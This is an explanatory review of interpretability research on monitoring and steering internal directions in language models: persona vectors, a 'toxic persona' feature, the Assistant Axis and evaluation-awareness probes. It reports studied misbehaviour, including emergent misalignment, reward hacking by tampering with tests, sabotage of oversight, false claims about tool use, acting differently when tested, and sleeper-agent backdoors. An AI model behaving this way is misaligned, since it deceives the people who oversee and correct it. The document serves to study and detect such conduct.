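# Monitoring and steering the same internal directions in language models: what the published case studies show

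## What do monitoring and steering each show, and why pair them?

Interpretability research studies the computations inside neural networks, while most testing examines only their outputs. In large language models, much of this work concerns single directions in the model's internal state that researchers interpret as representing recognisable concepts, such as flattery, refusal, or the recognition that a conversation is a test. Monitoring means running the model without intervening and measuring how far its internal state lies along such a direction. Steering means pushing the internal state along the direction and observing whether the model's behaviour changes. Safety teams would like to use monitoring to warn them of misconduct and steering to prevent it. Researchers have to test case by case whether one direction can serve both purposes, and the results so far differ.

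### Activations, directions and projections

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token is an activation. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back, so the vector at layer ℓ is a running total:

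h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector. This running total is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the channel through which a model's components exchange information. Because the stream is a sum, a steering vector that a researcher adds at layer 14 reaches the later layers exactly as if layer 14 had computed it.

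A direction is a vector v of length 1 in the same space. The projection of an activation onto it is the dot product

s = h · v

that is, multiply matching entries and sum. With two dimensions in place of several thousand, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). The projection is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

Monitoring and steering along a direction both assume that a straight line adequately describes how a model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including concepts that models encode along curved surfaces. They add that a direction that controls refusal may not be the only structure in the model that affects refusal.

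### Finding a direction

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. Collect activations on texts that have the property and on texts that lack it, average each set, and subtract:

v ∝ mean(h on texts with the property) − mean(h on texts without it)

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used sixteen pairs of prompts to find a direction running from "test" to "real use". In each pair, one prompt stated that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The difference between them gave the direction.

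A trained probe also needs labelled examples, but it learns its weights by minimising prediction errors. A linear probe predicts the label from w · h + b, where h is the activation and the weight vector w is the direction. Because training optimises only for correct predictions, w may use anything in the activation that helps predict the label, including features that are merely correlated with the property.

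Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a small network which learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with most of the z's at zero

Researchers then work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts on which its z is largest. The SAE's encoder computes the number z_i, while the vector d_i, which researchers add to steer the model, belongs to the decoder. Monitoring and steering "the same feature" therefore involve two different sets of weights, which are related through training but not identical.

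How well a direction works for detection or steering depends on the recipe used to find it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions along a continuous range from a probe-like direction to the plain difference in means. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection was.

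### Changing the activation

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. In the toy example α = 3 moves h from (2, 1) to (3.8, 3.4), and the projection rises from 2 to 5. Ablation removes whatever lies along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

This takes (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is zero. For SAE features, the usual version subtracts the feature's contribution, z_i d_i. Activation capping is gentler because it changes an activation only when the projection falls outside a chosen range.

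Steering a model hard enough in any direction will disturb it. Careful studies therefore repeat the experiment with random vectors of equal strength and attribute to the tested direction only the effect beyond what the random vectors produce. Sadeghi and Becker went further and compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally, so that no direction could appear more effective just by doing more damage.

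### Scoring a reading

Most of the monitoring results are AUCs (area under the curve, also written AUROC). An AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three of six rollouts (complete model responses) contain flattery. The flattering rollouts have projections of 5, 3 and 2, and the others have projections of 4, 1 and 0. The 5 is higher than all three of the non-flattering projections, and the 3 and the 2 are each higher than two of them. The direction therefore ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that positive cases tend to score lower than negative ones.

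Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If flattery counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the correlation in the same six rollouts is 0.49. (Spearman's version, which replaces values with their ranks, gives the same figure here because the projections are evenly spaced.) Correlation and AUC diverge when the behaviour is rare. If six rollouts in a hundred were flattering and the AUC were still 0.78, the rank correlation would fall to about 0.23, although the direction would rank the cases just as well as before. Misconduct in ordinary use is rare, so a small correlation means little without knowing how often the behaviour occurred and what random directions scored on the same data.

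### What each kind of evidence leaves open

A projection may predict behaviour even if the direction doesn't help cause it. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The projection may also track something else in the prompt, as Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) found in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, which gave them a label for every prompt. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, one direction predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.931. But BBH prompts open with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. On real user conversations, the same direction scored 0.477, no better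 than guessing.

Steering has the opposite limitation. It shows that the model's behaviour changes when someone forces the activation along the direction, but not whether the activation ever moves that way unprompted, or far enough to matter. The push may be much stronger than anything that occurs naturally. It may also act on several features at once, or change the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Ablation is closer to a test of natural use, because it only removes what was already there. But if ablation changes nothing, the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

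Monitoring and steering each supply some of the evidence the other lacks. If steering along a direction produces the behaviour, the direction is at least connected to that behaviour, and the projection is less likely to be a by-product with no effect on it. If the projection also rises when the behaviour occurs in undisturbed runs, the model moves along that direction without being steered. Even together, these results don't prove that the natural movement causes the behaviour. The projection could track some other cause, and steering along the same direction could produce the behaviour through a different mechanism.

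### Four possible outcomes

| | Steering changes the behaviour | Steering does no more than a random push |
|---|---|---|
| **Projection predicts the behaviour** | Reads and steers | Reads only |
| **Projection does not predict it** | Steers only | Neither |

An experiment by Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, fills most of the top row. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual statements falsely, and broke the direction of a truth probe on the model into SAE features. Of the 200 features most aligned with the probe, only 22 were also among the 200 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Ablating features on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features on only the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and ablating random features flipped 1 percent. The probe-only features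 come close to "reads only", because removing them shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones did, but had far less effect on the answers.

The small overlap between the two lists is a more robust finding than the difference in influence. The shared features had to pass a test of influence on the answer to enter the list, so their greater influence is to be expected. And when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other, the gap shrank to 12.2 versus 8.5 percent.

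In Donnelly and colleagues' study, the direction that scored 0.477 on real conversations is an example of "steers only". It is a difference in means from sixteen pairs of prompts. In those same conversations, the trained model wrote its section sign 14.8 percent of the time. Steering towards "test" raised the rate to 37.5 percent, and steering towards "real use" cut it to 0.9 percent. So the direction strongly affected the behaviour but did not predict which conversations would show it. A different probe reached 0.794 at the same point in the text, so the information was present. The result therefore applies only to the direction tested, and another direction for the same concept in the same model may give a different result. The result also depends on where each method was applied, since the steering acted on six layers at once, while the reading came from one layer just before the model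 began to reason. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), a study of models that handle several kinds of input, likewise found that the layers where a concept is easiest to read tend to come after those where an intervention works best.

"Neither" is the weakest result of the four. It may mean that the concept plays no part, or only that the researchers chose a poor direction, layer or token.

How much a mismatch between monitoring and steering matters depends on the purpose. An alarm only has to predict the behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. It picked out the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99, without anyone needing to know whether the direction it used caused anything. Someone who wants to prevent or explain the behaviour also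 needs to know whether the direction causes it.

### Variation between prompts, samples and checkpoints

A projection predicts behaviour if the two vary together. This can happen across prompts, where some requests draw misconduct and others don't. It can also happen across samples of one prompt, because a model usually picks each token with some randomness and can behave well in one run and badly in the next. Or it can happen across checkpoints, the versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. A direction that predicts behaviour across one of these may not predict it across another.

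What a reading can show depends partly on when and where the researcher takes it. An activation at the last token of the prompt is the same in every sample of that prompt, because the model has not yet generated anything. Researchers can use such a reading to distinguish between prompts, but not to explain why one response to a prompt went wrong when others did not. For that, they have to take readings during the response. Donnelly and colleagues needed only one sample per prompt for their labels, since the rate of the section sign hardly changed when they sampled again. Their results therefore concern differences between prompts.

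Heidari and colleagues found a direction that distinguished benchmark questions from ordinary chat in six open-weight models, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, but barely tracked whether individual responses showed awareness of being tested. They ran 1,000 benchmark prompts three times each and had a second model score the responses for that awareness. The correlation between a prompt's projection onto the direction and the judge's score stayed below 0.19 at every layer. At least 93.9 percent of responses scored zero, which alone would hold the correlation down. Stronger evidence against the direction is that it did no better than random directions in four of the six models. Steering with it nevertheless raised the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points, on a scale from 0 to 3, in the four models where they tried it.

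The pattern looked more orderly across training. In the larger of two Olmo3 models, a family whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints, the share of responses with any sign of test awareness rose from 0.9 percent before fine-tuning to 3.4 percent after the first round and 6.1 percent in the final reasoning version. The separation between test and chat prompts also improved after the first round, then levelled off. On average, the two signals rise together, but the trend is based on only four checkpoints, and fine-tuning changes much else in a model. The direction itself can also change during training. Heidari and colleagues extracted it afresh at each stage and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The directions from the fine-tuned versions had a similarity of at least 0.998 with each other but only 0.83 with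 the base model's, and the corresponding base-model figure for the smaller Olmo3 was 0.72. A change in projection between the base model and a fine-tuned version may therefore reflect a change in the model's state or in the direction.

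## Do persona vectors that steer a model also track its character in chat and fine-tuning?

Persona vectors are directions that represent character traits, and researchers have used the same vectors both to steer models and to monitor them. They come from a study by members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, which the company announced in *Persona vectors* (2025). The team worked with two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information). Steering with the vectors brought out all three. The team also measured the vectors in chats under different system prompts and in training data, and proposed measuring them during training. These measurements predicted large differences in character well but were less informative about small differences between ordinary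 conversations.

### From a description to a vector

The method starts with a trait's name and a plain-language description. An automated pipeline turns the description into prompts that elicit opposite behaviours, such as evil and non-evil answers. The model responds to both kinds of prompt, and the vector is the difference between its mean activations on responses that show the trait and on responses that don't (a difference-in-means vector). Anthropic's team also built vectors for politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

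Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed this method on a newer Qwen model in *Behavioral Couplings*, which describes the steps in more detail. For each behaviour, they used five prompts that elicit it and five that elicit a contrasting behaviour or a refusal. They sampled 500 responses from each group and had a second language model discard those that did not do what their prompt asked. At each layer, they then took the difference between the two groups' mean activations over the response tokens.

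Researchers still have to choose which layer to steer. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) ran the original pipeline unmodified on the same two models. They steered Qwen at layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination, and Llama at layer 16 for both.

The recipe collects responses with the trait from a model instructed to show it, so the vector may also capture whatever else comes with following such instructions, such as a theatrical tone. This is a weakness for monitoring, because a high projection could then mean that the model is playing a villain on request.

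To validate the vectors, Anthropic's team added them to the model's activations during generation. The evil vector made the model talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent facts. Tang and colleagues instead subtracted the sycophancy and hallucination vectors from the original chat models. The trait scores were initially 4 to 34 percent, and subtraction brought them below 6 percent for both traits. The text stayed coherent except when the hallucination vector was subtracted from Llama, where the coherence score fell to 40 percent at the highest strength.

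A model may still represent a trait when the pipeline fails to produce a working vector for it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, reports that the standard protocol failed to extract some directions, which the researchers recovered by taking a persona vector from a related fine-tuned version of the model.

### Reading the vector before the model answers

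Anthropic's team ran its main test of monitoring in chat by writing system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message, that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The team combined these prompts with a range of user questions, measured the projection onto the trait's vector before the model responded, and scored the response for the trait. When the evil vector was strongly active, the response tended to be evil, and the same pattern held for sycophancy and hallucination.

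The reading is taken before the model responds, so it cannot merely reflect bad text that the model has already produced. But a reading taken at that point can only distinguish between prompts, and the researchers designed these prompts to make the trait vary as widely as possible.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model answers four questions under a system prompt that discourages flattery. The projections are 1, 1, 3 and 3, and the flattery scores are 0, 20, 0 and 20. Under a system prompt that encourages flattery, the projections are 11, 11, 13 and 13, and the scores are 80, 100, 80 and 100. The correlation between projection and flattery is zero within each system prompt, but 0.95 across all eight answers. Almost all of the apparent predictive power comes from the difference between the two system prompts, which anyone could see by reading them.

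A deployed assistant usually keeps one system prompt for thousands of conversations, so the correlation within a system prompt is what matters to its developer. The graded prompts don't establish that correlation. Heidari and colleagues' direction for test awareness separated benchmark questions from ordinary chat but hardly tracked which individual responses showed awareness, and persona vectors could have a similar weakness. Anthropic also proposed using persona vectors to catch gradual drift over a long conversation, and later researchers tested this use with a related direction, the Assistant Axis.

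Despite these limits, the evidence supports using persona vectors to alert developers to large shifts in a model's character. If a user's jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) shifts the model's character as far as an explicit instruction would, the vector should register it, and the developer may have no other way of noticing.

### Character shifts from training data

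Fine-tuning can change a model's character by accident. Anthropic's team built several datasets that have this effect, including Mistake GSM8K II, which consists of maths questions with wrong answers. The answers contain nothing evil or flattering, but models trained on them became more evil and sycophantic and hallucinated more.

Why this happens becomes clearer if one thinks of fine-tuning as steering. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to individuate minds in language models, points out that some fine-tuning techniques can in effect add a constant vector b to the residual stream. If b happens to be a multiple of a persona vector,

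b = αv

then the fine-tuned model behaves exactly as if someone were steering it with strength α at every token. The model picks up a general character because moving along one existing direction is an easier way to fit the data than learning a narrow habit from scratch.

If that is right, it should be possible to predict from the training data which way the model will move. Anthropic's team used the activation of a persona vector on a training sample to estimate how much the sample would increase the trait, and called this estimate the projection difference. It predicted well which of their flawed datasets would induce which traits. They then applied it to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. For each trait, they fine-tuned separate models on samples with a high projection difference, samples with a low one, and random samples. Models trained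 on the high samples showed more of the trait than those trained on random samples, and models trained on the low samples typically showed less.

The team had a language model remove every sample that openly showed the trait before they made the selection, and the pattern held. This suggests that the high samples did not simply contain flattery or invented facts, which an ordinary text filter would also have found. A person would not have suspected some of the remaining samples. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to underspecified questions promoted hallucination.

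This is stronger evidence for monitoring than the graded system prompts, because the conversations were real and nobody had written them to vary the trait. The team also tested the prediction by training on the data. But they predicted the average character of a model after training on a whole set of samples, and such a prediction can work even if the estimate is noisy for each conversation, as long as it sorts thousands of them into useful groups.

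Comparing readings from before and after training also requires a direction that represents the same trait in both models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence for this, reporting that vectors extracted from early checkpoints of an OLMo-3 base model still steer the same traits in the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. This is weaker support for monitoring than for steering, because an old vector can keep its effect on behaviour while the usual level of the projection shifts for unrelated reasons. A monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would then go off too often or too rarely.

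### Steering against the trait, and toward it

Anthropic's team tried two ways of keeping flawed data from changing a model's character. One was to subtract the persona vector after training, while the fine-tuned model generated text. This reversed the unwanted changes but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects.

The other method, preventative steering, sounds backwards. The team added the evil vector, for instance, while the model was training on the flawed data, and removed it when training was over. The resulting models kept their good behaviour and lost little or nothing on MMLU. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine, but simple arithmetic explains it better. Suppose the flawed data are easiest to predict when the activations sit a distance δ further along the trait direction. Training will then push the weights to produce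 a shift β of about that size. If a researcher supplies a shift α from outside during training, the weights only have to make up the rest:

β ≈ δ − α

With δ = 3 and no steering, the model finishes training with a shift of 3. With α = 2, steering supplies 2 of that shift during training and is then removed, so the model finishes with a shift of 1. With α = 3, steering supplies the full shift, so training doesn't push the weights along the direction, though they can still learn whatever else the data contain. In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) similarly describe a model trained on bad data as able to learn either the specific task or a broader trait. Preventative steering removes the training pressure to learn the trait.

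The argument depends on the premise that a shift along the trait direction makes the flawed data easier to predict. An OpenAI experiment confirms this for a similar direction. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took GPT-4o before any fine-tuning and steered it along an SAE feature for a toxic character. Its prediction error fell on all their datasets of incorrect advice and rose on almost all their datasets of correct advice, and the change in error helped to distinguish the two kinds of data. Training on incorrect advice can therefore reduce the error by moving the model in this direction, without changing anything else.

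An independent test by Tang and colleagues gave less clear-cut results. They fine-tuned the two original models and the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on data full of sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait to between 89 and 100 percent. They repeated the training with preventative steering at strengths up to 3. Unlike earlier tests, theirs also measured how often the models complied with requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

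| Vector | Model | Trait remaining at strength 3 | Harmful requests that succeed, strength 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

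MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths, which agrees with Anthropic's result. Steering only partly suppressed the targeted trait, and it suppressed hallucination weakly. But the hallucination vector had a large effect on refusals, and most of that effect appeared at strengths of 1.25 or less, where all three models still had hallucination rates above 96 percent.

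Part of the explanation is that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had damaged refusal, so the steering may have been undoing that damage. But if the vector represented only hallucination, hallucination should have responded first. The vector seems to represent something about compliance too. This matters for monitoring because a rise in the "hallucination" projection during training might partly reflect a model that has stopped refusing. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once and steered a single layer, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the two effects is large enough to persist despite considerable noise.

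### OpenAI's persona features

Anthropic's team had named a trait and then built a vector for it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI instead started with models that had already become misaligned and searched for directions that had changed. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model malicious in general. When asked for quick ways to make money, one GPT-4o model they had trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

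Their SAE had 2.1 million features and took its input from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, averaged each feature's activation, and ranked the features by how much that average rose across nine misaligned models. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they tuned the steering strength so that no more than 10 percent of the output was incoherent, and then identified the ten strongest features.

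The best of them, ranked 10th, was named the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat logs on jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestrained character. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

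The same feature also worked for monitoring. Its rise after fine-tuning separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. That separation is less surprising given that the team chose the feature partly because it had risen in many of those same models. The feature's peak activation also distinguished persona jailbreak prompts from harmless instructions with an AUC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUC of 0.93. These scores reflect what the prompt contains, regardless of whether the model complied.

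Wang and colleagues' most interesting claim is that the toxic persona feature gave early warning of misalignment. They trained models on 6,000-example mixtures of good and bad data, varying the share that was bad. Misalignment appeared in their main behavioural test once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. The feature had already risen clearly at 5 percent bad data, when the behavioural score was still zero.

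"Early" here means with less bad data. The result shows that the feature is more sensitive than this particular test, which used 44 questions and counted only malicious or illegal answers. Each mixture produced a separate model, so the result doesn't show that the feature rises before the behaviour in a single training run. When the team ran a wider set of tests on the code mixtures, the tendency to write vulnerable code rose above its normal level with less bad data than the broader misbehaviour did. A developer who had tested for vulnerable code might have found the problem without looking inside the model, but monitoring the feature doesn't require guessing in advance which narrow problem to test for.

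A second case involves reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat on the measure used to score its work. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding examples that tampered with tests or hard-coded the expected answers. The resulting model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model that had not learned to cheat. Other tests did find problems. The model was more likely to claim that it had used tools it did not have, to remove safety oversight in constructed scenarios, and to invent facts about events after its training data ended.

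The steering results only partly matched this alarm. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o increased invented facts and sabotage of oversight, but not false claims about tools. A different feature, active on conversations where one character lies to another, was among the best at producing those claims. So a monitor on the toxic persona feature would have flagged a model that habitually makes false claims about tools, even though the feature does not seem to cause them. That is acceptable for an alarm, but subtracting the feature would probably not stop the false claims.

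In two other cases, the toxic persona feature's activity did not match the model's behaviour. GPT-4o versions that the team fine-tuned on human-written data sometimes gave misaligned answers without strong activity in the feature. Those models had also become incoherent, and misalignment fell below 1 percent once the team excluded the incoherent checkpoints, so this was probably a different problem that the feature should not be expected to detect. The second mismatch is harder to dismiss. The team took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on good health advice. Its misalignment dropped to 0.5 percent in 35 steps, but the feature's activity fell only partway back to its original level. The remaining activity may be harmless, or the model may still be easier to misalign than it was originally. Only further training or harder tests could show which.

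Misalignment also involves features that become less active. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features at the bottom of the ranking and found that turning several of them back up could re-align the misaligned models. A monitor that tracks only increases in the toxic persona would miss these decreases.

### Whether the features that rise most also steer best

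OpenAI selected its ten features because their activity had risen and steering with them had an effect. That selection makes the two kinds of evidence look more closely matched than they are, since the activity of the other 990 candidates had also risen. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined the features that fail the steering test. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on harmful medical, legal or security advice, and fine-tuned the same models on good advice from the same fields. Comparing the two versions removes changes that come from the subject matter alone.

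Most of the 200 features that rose furthest had no obvious link to misalignment and tracked things like conversation structure or particular tokens. Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 candidates per model from the remaining features, choosing those that had risen and whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or similar themes, and those that had fallen and whose descriptions suggested refusal and safety. Steering with about 20 percent of these candidates made an aligned model misaligned. How far a feature had risen did not correlate with how well it steered.

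As a control, they drew 50 features at random for each model from the same 200 that had risen most, and steered with those. The table gives the average rate of misaligned answers when each feature is steered at its best strength, with incoherent answers kept to 10 percent or less.

| Model | Features chosen by meaning | Random features from the same top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
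| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

So a feature's activation can rise reliably when a model becomes misaligned, even if steering with that feature alone has no effect. Such features could be useful in a detector, but a researcher who judged causal importance by the size of the rise would mostly pick the wrong ones.

A feature that causes misalignment when steered up may not cure it when steered down. In Gemma 3 27B, steering up a feature for a harmful jailbreak persona made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with 35 percent after the worst fine-tuning. But when Vetter and colleagues took misaligned Qwen and Gemma 2 models and subtracted the features that best induced misalignment, this did not consistently cure them. Those models had presumably become misaligned in another way. In Llama, the most effective remedy for bad medical training was to steer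 up a feature for claims about being an assistant, which had weakened during fine-tuning. This cut the rate of misaligned answers from 22.9 to 1.7 percent.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, avoided the selection problem by steering with the whole observed shift in activations. They ran identical prompts through a base model and a version fine-tuned on insecure code, then averaged the difference in activations. Their vector is therefore the same change that a monitor comparing the two models would measure. Adding it to the base model made it comply with harmful requests across many unrelated subjects, often more readily than the fine-tuned model did. This ties the observed shift to the behaviour more closely than a separately constructed persona vector can. But their main tests used an amplified version of the shift, and the effect declined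 at high strengths as the output broke down, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the shift affects behaviour at its natural size.

Steering at one layer also appears to be a poor approximation of training. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained models on unsafe advice in one field and measured how far the unsafe behaviour spread to others. When they trained only three consecutive layers, the behaviour generally spread further if those layers were early in the model than if they were late. They then steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with vectors for unsafe answers, one layer at a time. Steering worked best in the middle layers, and the decline in spread towards the later layers did not appear. If fine-tuning were only a constant push along a persona direction, the two patterns should be more alike.

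The same study gives monitoring some competition from plain behavioural testing. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the rate of a behaviour in the training field, p_in, with its rate in another field, p_out, over five models and many training settings. After converting both rates with the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, Φ⁻¹, they found nearly a straight line for each pair of fields:

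Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ a + b Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Someone who has fitted the line's a and b on earlier models can estimate how unsafe a new model's home-repair advice will be from its answers to medical questions, without reading its activations. On models left out of the fit, the line explained a median of 94 percent of the variation for sycophancy and 67 percent for unsafe advice. This method requires knowing which behaviour to count and having earlier models to fit. A persona vector also requires a named trait, but unlike the line, it can be used to assess training data before training.

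Both approaches cover only the traits that someone thought to measure, and Hahm and colleagues found a case where steering toward one trait also brought out another. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters, each with a harmless behaviour and an unrelated harmful one. One character explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged people from having friends. After this training the model showed neither behaviour. They then used the persona-vector method to build a vector for the harmless behaviour alone, and steered the model with it. The model showed the harmful behaviour too, in up to 70 percent of its answers for the duck character and up to 90 percent for a character who was interested in quantum mechanics and planned to conquer humanity. These are the highest values from a search over layers and steering strengths, and at many settings the harmful behaviour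 did not appear. A model without the document training never showed it.

The two vectors might have overlapped, so Hahm and colleagues removed from the harmless vector any component along the harmful one and steered again. The harmful behaviour still appeared in up to 60 and 80 percent of answers for the same two characters. The link between the two behaviours must therefore come at least partly from how later layers respond to the steering vector. A developer would not have found this link by checking beforehand that the steering vector had no component along any known harmful direction.

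## Does the Assistant Axis predict persona drift, and does limiting it prevent harm?

A persona vector represents a single trait, while the Assistant Axis represents how far a model is acting as the helpful AI assistant its developers trained it to be, rather than some other character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used it to study persona drift, in which a model slips out of its default character during a conversation and behaves in harmful or bizarre ways. They found that models move away from the Assistant in certain kinds of conversation, and that this movement is moderately correlated with harmful answers. Preventing the movement cut harmful answers to one kind of attack prompt by more than half. The evidence that this also works when a conversation goes wrong without an attack is weaker, because it comes from a handful of individual conversations.

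### Building the axis

Lu and colleagues studied three open-weight chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another language model, they wrote 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and five system prompts to elicit each one. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Asking every question under each prompt gave 1,200 responses per role. As with persona vectors, a second model filtered the responses, and the researchers averaged the activations from those in which the model fully took on the role to get a vector for that role. They also averaged the activations from another 1,200 responses, generated with no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself", to represent the default Assistant.

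The axis is the difference in means between the two:

v ∝ mean(h as the default Assistant) − mean(vectors of all fully played roles)

A high projection means that the model is close to its default character.

One can compute such a difference for any group of characters, so the calculation alone doesn't show that the axis is important to the model. Better evidence comes from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, that direction, the first component, had evaluators and consultants near one end and characters such as bards and ghosts near the other. The default Assistant was 3 percent of the way in from the edge, compared with 27 to 50 percent on the next nine components. The cosine similarity between the first component and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer. Resemblance to the Assistant is therefore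 roughly the main way these characters differ inside the models, although a list with fewer fantastical roles might have given a different result.

The axis also seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. When Lu and colleagues added it to base models, which haven't had that training, and let them complete phrases such as "My job is to", the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. So the direction partly represents helpful, professional people in general, and chat training presumably added the association with being an AI.

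*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), a later study, used the persona-vector method to make a similar direction, with just five roles from the far end of the axis as the contrast. Its similarity to the published axis was 0.831, so the exact choice of roles matters little. Language matters more, as the average similarity to the English axis was 0.725 for vectors from high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, and 0.604 for low-resource ones. The low-resource vectors were also about half as long, which means the Assistant and the other characters lie closer together. A monitor with an alarm threshold set on English conversations could easily misjudge conversations in other languages.

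### Which conversations move the model

To track the target model's position on the axis through whole conversations, Lu and colleagues had a frontier model play the user. They wrote five user profiles for each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. One profile was a graduate student struggling with perfectionism. With 20 topics per profile, this gave 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. They repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. The target model had no system prompt. At each turn, the researchers averaged its activations over all conversations in each domain and projected the average onto the axis.

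In coding and writing conversations, the projection fell slightly but mostly stayed in the Assistant's range. It fell much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, in all three target models and with all three simulated users. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because users asked it to write in particular voices. Llama drifted most in discussions of whether an AI has experiences.

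These curves show the typical course of a conversation in each domain but not how widely individual conversations varied, so a developer can't use them to estimate how often a therapy-like conversation would leave the Assistant's range. The simulated users also had instructions to evoke "interesting persona behavior", which may have made drift more common than it is with real users.

Fifteen turns is also short for coding work. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long sessions in which models work as coding agents, reports persona drift across 23 models from ten organisations, though the amount varied greatly between models. The drift was mostly in how the models presented themselves and in their tone. Shortening the conversation history, as agent software does to save space, did not reliably reset it. These results suggest that coding keeps a model in character less reliably than it appeared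 to in the shorter conversations. However, judges scored the models' behaviour, not their internal activity, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the models moved along the Assistant Axis.

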